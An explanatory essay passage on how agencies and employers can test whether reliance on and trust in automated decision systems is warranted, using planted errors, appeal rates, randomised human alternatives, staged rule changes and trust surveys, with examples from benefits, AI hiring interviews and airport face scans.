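Agencies can also test whether staff notice mistakes. The fault in Allegheny County provided an accidental test, but De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that it would have been unethical to introduce such a fault on purpose in live cases. A trainer could instead put errors into old, closed cases and count how many of them staff catch. Suppose staff catch 20% of the planted errors and correctly override 1% of the system's live decisions. If real errors are about as easy to spot as the planted ones, the system's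 error rate is around 5%. If staff catch 90% of the planted errors, the same 1% of overrides suggests an error rate of only about 1.1%, and the fact that they didn't override the other decisions would be good evidence that the system works.

### When appeals go up

Appeals can rise because decisions have got worse, or because more people with an existing grievance manage to complain. If 1,000 people a year receive a wrong refusal and the share who appeal goes from 5% to 15%, the agency will get 100 more appeals without making any more mistakes. Officials may still worry that the increase will make the agency look worse.

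In Medicare Advantage, people appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019 and 11.5% in 2024, and insurers kept overturning more than eight in ten of the denials appealed. The share of all denials known to have been reversed therefore rose from about 6% to about 9%. Patients and doctors may have become more aware that appeals succeed, or insurers may have become more careless, and the appeal figures are consistent with both.

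An agency can test whether people appeal rarely because they accept its decisions or because appealing is hard. It could send its usual refusal letter to a random half of refused applicants, and send the other half a clearer letter with an appeal form already filled in. Suppose 4% of the first group appeal and win 80% of the time, while 12% of the second group appeal and win 70% of the time. Because the agency assigned the letters at random after deciding the cases, the decisions were equally good in both groups, and the different appeal and overturn rates don't reflect a change in their quality. The clearer letter exposed more errors, raising the proven minimum error rate from 3.2% of refusals to 8.4%.

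## Whether a partial way out restores the signal

An agency can give a small random group of its captive users a real alternative and use their choices to estimate what everyone else would do. Where nobody can leave, it can change the rules or the system and observe how people respond.

### A human alternative for a random few

Suppose a benefits agency decides every claim with an AI system. To find out how many claimants would avoid the system if they could, the agency first trains staff to decide claims as quickly as the system does. It then picks 2,000 new claimants at random. Half go through the AI system as usual. The other half can choose, before anyone looks at their claim, between the AI system and a member of staff. Independent checkers later decide all 2,000 cases again without knowing who or what decided them the first time.

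| Group | People | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No choice, AI decides | 1,000 | 102 (10.2%) |
| Given a choice | 1,000 | 78 (7.8%) |
| Of these, chose the AI | 700 | 42 (6%) |
| Of these, chose staff | 300 | 36 (12%) |

The agency offered the choice to a random sample of claimants, and 300 of them chose staff. This suggests that about 30% of all its claimants would do so, give or take three percentage points. Usage figures could not have shown this because usage was 100% by design. In the exit-cost model, the agency has reduced the exit cost to nearly zero for a sample of its users.

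The fair comparison is between the two random groups, because people with complicated cases may be more likely to ask for a person. Comparing only the last two rows would make staff look twice as error-prone as the AI. Across the random groups, having a choice led to 24 fewer errors. The 700 who chose the AI got the same service they would have had anyway, so the improvement must come from the other 300. Their error rate fell by 24 ÷ 300, or 8 percentage points, which means the AI would have got about 20% of their cases wrong. Their choice was therefore informative, since the people who left were the ones the AI served worst. A gap of 24 errors could just about be chance in groups this small, so a real trial should be several times larger.

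Something close to this has already happened in recruitment. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned job applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in every group. According to the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), the trial randomised 67,056 applications and assigned 53,660 of them to either a human or the AI without offering a choice, which leaves about 13,400 in the choice group.

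Nearly four in five applicants who could choose between an AI and a human interviewer picked the AI, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. But they could book an AI interview sooner, so some may have picked it just to finish earlier. For the choice to measure trust, the human interview has to be available equally soon.

The AI interviews increased job offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and the number of people still employed after 30 days by 17%, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Applicants rated the AI and human interviews about equally. An applicant can't know whether a different interviewer would have got them the job, so the ratings didn't reflect the difference that probably mattered most to them. More offers don't prove the hiring decisions were better, but the higher retention suggests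 the extra recruits weren't badly matched to the work.

People can also prefer one service to another when neither affects what they do. In the experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a possible lottery win between themselves and a donation, after talking to an AI, another participant or nobody. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither adviser changed what people decided. An agency that measured only how many people chose each service wouldn't know whether their choice of service affected the outcome.

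Offering people a choice can also harm them. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up analysis of the recruitment trial that examines what employers might infer from an applicant's choice of interviewer. If employers treat the choice as a clue to ability, weaker applicants can end up worse off than with no choice, according to a summary by Innovative Human Capital. Likewise, a benefits official might suspect that a claimant who avoids the AI has something to hide. The agency should keep the choice out of the records its fraud investigators see, and tell claimants so. Otherwise some people who distrust the AI will choose it anyway to avoid suspicion.

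### Airport face scans

Many organisations already let people opt out with no apparent penalty. At security checkpoints in US airports, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses cameras to compare travellers' faces with their identity documents. *Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025), a report by the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful uses of AI, says that TSA had more than 2,100 of these devices at over 250 airports by May 2025. Travellers can refuse, and TSA promises that those who do will get a standard identity check and keep their place in line. *You don't have to let TSA scan your face* (Miller, 2026), published in late November, says that refusing will almost certainly have no major repercussions.

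If that were everyone's experience, a low refusal rate would suggest that most travellers were content with the scans. Buolamwini and colleagues analysed 420 survey responses about journeys through 91 airports between March 2024 and June 2025. Of the respondents, 55.5% saw no sign about opting out, and 99% said no officer told them they could.

Of the 174 who didn't ask to opt out, 83 didn't know they could, 48 said the camera scanned them before they had a chance, and 35 were uncomfortable asking or feared the consequences. The other eight said only that they hadn't asked. A count of completed scans would have made all 174 look equally willing.

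Refusing wasn't always easy either. Of the 237 who asked to opt out, 195 succeeded, 29 did not, and the rest were unsure. Officers set 27 travellers aside for extra manual screening, which contributed to one of them missing a flight. Respondents also said officers gave them false information, such as that opting out would put them on a list or that the police would be called. An officer wrongly told Jeff Merkley, a US senator who has campaigned against the scans, that opting out would cause delays, according to Biometric Update's report on an investigation by the government's privacy oversight board.

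These percentages don't describe travellers in general, because the League recruited respondents through a campaign that also told people about their right to refuse. Ordinary travellers are probably less likely to know about that right. People who had a bad experience also had more reason to fill in the survey, so it may exaggerate how often officers are hostile. A survey by Ipsos for the US Travel Association, an industry body, found that 78% of travellers supported TSA's use of biometrics, according to Biometric Update's *Airport biometrics one thing most Americans agree on*. Most people might well accept a scan if an officer asked them clearly, but TSA's count of scans can't confirm this.

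TSA's complaint figures can't show whether travelers trust its face scans either. TSA identified 97 complaints about the scans between May 2023 and February 2024, when it was receiving about 2,000 reports of all kinds a day, but its complaint process had no category for facial recognition.

Even if people were completely free to refuse, the refusal rate would need careful interpretation. In the League's survey, 202 people raised concerns about privacy or the handling of their data, and only 38 mentioned technical accuracy. Many refusals would therefore be evidence about a contract such as "deletes my photo", and little evidence about whether the camera identifies people correctly. TSA would have to ask people why they refused.

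A Senate bill described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) would allow the scans only for travellers who opt in. This would protect people who don't know their rights, but the opt-in rate would be ambiguous too, since some people who don't object won't bother to opt in. For measurement, it would be better if officers asked every traveller to choose between a scan and a standard check, with equally short queues for both.

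### What the law lets people refuse

A right to refuse a system beforehand produces different evidence from a right to have a person review its decision afterwards. Someone who refuses beforehand expresses a view of the system without knowing what it would have decided. Most current laws offer review. Requests for it come mostly from people the decision went against, and these requests have the same weaknesses as appeal rates.

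Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation comes close to a right to refuse. It gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. But it makes exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises the decision and includes suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, people can still demand human intervention and contest the result. A benefits agency would be more likely to use the third exception. Article 22 also doesn't apply if a human contributes meaningfully to the decision. However, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision when lenders rely heavily on it.

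Britain relaxed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to automate most significant decisions, provided they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get human intervention. Stricter limits still apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as health records, which matters for disability benefits.

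The EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that staff can oversee and override them. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the part such a system played in certain decisions about them. Neither provision lets a claimant insist on a human decision. Few people are likely to benefit from either before December 2027, when the main high-risk rules start.

In the United States, California comes closest to a right to refuse. From 1 January 2027, its privacy regulations will require many businesses to offer an opt-out if they use technology in place of human judgement for significant decisions, such as those about loans or housing. A business can offer a suitable human appeal instead. The rules don't cover public agencies, so they won't help a benefit claimant. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that included an appeal, with human review where technically feasible,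 but postponed it the following year.

Reviews can also make people feel better about an automated process. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites two studies by Zhou and colleagues (2026) in which job applicants reacted better to an organisation if a human manager reviewed the AI's rejection. That is a good reason to offer reviews, but an agency's satisfaction score may rise after it introduces them even if the reviewers never change a decision.

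### When the human service is expensive or worse

Organisations often automate decisions to save money, and running a human service alongside the AI reduces the savings. The extra cost could be modest for the trial described above. If a human decision costs £50, serving the 300 claimants who choose staff would cost £15,000. Re-checking all 2,000 cases at that price would cost £100,000, but an agency should be re-checking a random sample anyway. Permanently serving 30% of a million claimants would cost £15 million a year. The need for evidence can justify a trial, but a permanent right to a human decision would need other reasons, such as dignity or having staff who can take over if the AI fails.

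Automation also saves less than it first appears to if staff have to check its work. eWeek reports that in the recruitment trial, recruiters took about twice as long to review notes from an AI interview as notes from a human one.

A more serious objection is that the human alternative may be worse. The AI interviewers in the trial seem to have been better at identifying suitable applicants. In Amsterdam, the staff who screened welfare applications had biases of their own. If claimants prefer a sympathetic official who makes more mistakes, giving them the choice could cost some of them money they are entitled to.

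This is a reason to compare outcomes as well as uptake. If staff make far more errors than the AI, the agency should stop the trial and correct the decisions. It should also tell claimants any error rates it already knows, since people can't choose sensibly without them. If it doesn't know the rates for either service, it can't assume that the AI is safer.

The objection does expose a limit of this design. Uptake can only show how the system compares with the alternative on offer. If the AI gets 10% of cases wrong and staff get 20% wrong, most people may sensibly choose the AI, but one wrong payment in ten could still be unacceptable. The re-check has to establish whether the AI's error rate is acceptable.

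### Relaxing a rule in stages

An employer that has made an AI tool compulsory can learn how much of the tool's use is voluntary by relaxing the rule at a few sites, then at a few more each month. Before relaxing the rule anywhere, it records how often staff use the tool and what they use it for. Each month it compares the change in use at the sites where the rule has been relaxed with the change at sites still under the old rule. If some use disappears only where the rule was relaxed, the rule was probably the reason for it.

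The Chinese medical-device company unintentionally created a comparison when some of its branches cut the 200-query quota before others. Most of the queries that disappeared were repeated or off-task. Because the company hadn't chosen the dates at random, Gong and colleagues had to check that the branches were comparable before the cuts. They also checked whether news of the lower quota had spread early. Any early news apparently had little effect, because many employees kept sending about 200 queries until their own branch changed its target.

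An employer planning ahead could avoid much of the doubt by randomizing the order in which sites change the rule. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial, and *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) includes it among the designs for testing algorithms that assist human decisions. Changing the rule for a whole site at once also keeps colleagues who sit together under the same rule.

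Lowering a quota is less informative than removing it. Under the new target, the first 100 queries a month were still compulsory, and 11% of active employees sent exactly 100. To find out how many they would send by choice, the company would have had to remove the quota in some branches.

A public agency could use the same method on a phone line where callers have to talk to a bot first. Suppose each region gets 10,000 calls a month, and the agency lets callers in one region skip the bot and speak to a person just as quickly. If 6,500 skip it, callers would have chosen only 3,500 of the 10,000 bot conversations. The agency would still have to check the bot's answers to those 3,500, because people may willingly use a bot that misinforms them. Some of the lost use may also have been valuable, for example if the bot would have solved a caller's problem faster.

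### Changing the quality and watching trust

The third design needs no way out. Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring people's trust in a system, changing how trustworthy the system really is, and measuring their trust again. The more trust changes in response, the more of it was warranted.

Suppose an AI system pays the wrong benefit in 5% of cases, and 70% of claimants say they trust it. A faulty update doubles the error rate to 10%, but when the agency surveys claimants again, 70% still say they trust it. Claimants were equally likely to express trust in either version, so the likelihood ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.7, or 1. If the surveys are accurate, the trust came from something other than the error rate, perhaps the agency's reputation or a clear website. By Jacovi and colleagues' definition, the trust was already unwarranted before the update, even if a 5% error rate was low enough to deserve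 it.

The result applies only to this contract and this size of change. The same claimants might stop trusting a system that got half its payments wrong or took three months to answer.

A constant 70% can also be misleading if the survey is small. In every 1,000 claimants, the update causes 50 more wrong payments, and about 35 of the people affected would have trusted the system beforehand. Even if all 35 noticed the mistake and lost their trust, the share who trust the system would fall only to 66.5%. With 1,000 respondents in each survey, the margin of error for the change is about four points, so the agency could easily miss the drop. With 10,000 in each, the margin would be about 1.3 points. A cheaper option is to survey the people whose payments the checkers found to be wrong, since any loss of trust from personal experience should be concentrated among them.

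The agency also needs a comparison group that stays on the old version. Suppose trust in that group rises from 70% to 76% over the same period because people are getting used to having no choice. The agency would then expect trust in the new version to reach 76% as well, so an unchanged 70% is six points lower than expected.

Deliberately doubling the error rate for captive users would be wrong. Among 100,000 claimants it would cause 5,000 extra wrong payments, and the people affected could neither refuse the experiment nor leave the system. Jacovi and colleagues' method doesn't require adding errors, because they also suggest improving the system or replacing it with one that is always right. An agency could approximate an error-free system by having experts correct every decision for a random group of claimants before the letters go out. If those claimants trust the system no more than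 everyone else does, their trust probably isn't following its accuracy. This would be weaker evidence than if trust had stayed the same after new errors, because someone who gets the right payment may not notice anything unusual.

The agency can run the test during an ordinary model update, without creating a change just for research. It can introduce the update for a random half of its claimants, re-check a sample of decisions from both versions, and survey both groups before moving everyone to the better one. The website, letters and waiting times have to stay the same, or people may be responding to those instead. The agency also shouldn't advertise the new version as more accurate until the survey is over, because the announcement could itself raise trust.

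Some updates will unexpectedly make the system worse, so the agency should re-check decisions from the first days of the rollout and agree in advance on an error rate at which it will withdraw the update and correct the payments. It can still survey the people who received the faulty version after telling them about the mistake and paying what it owes them, but their answers will also reflect how it handled the correction.
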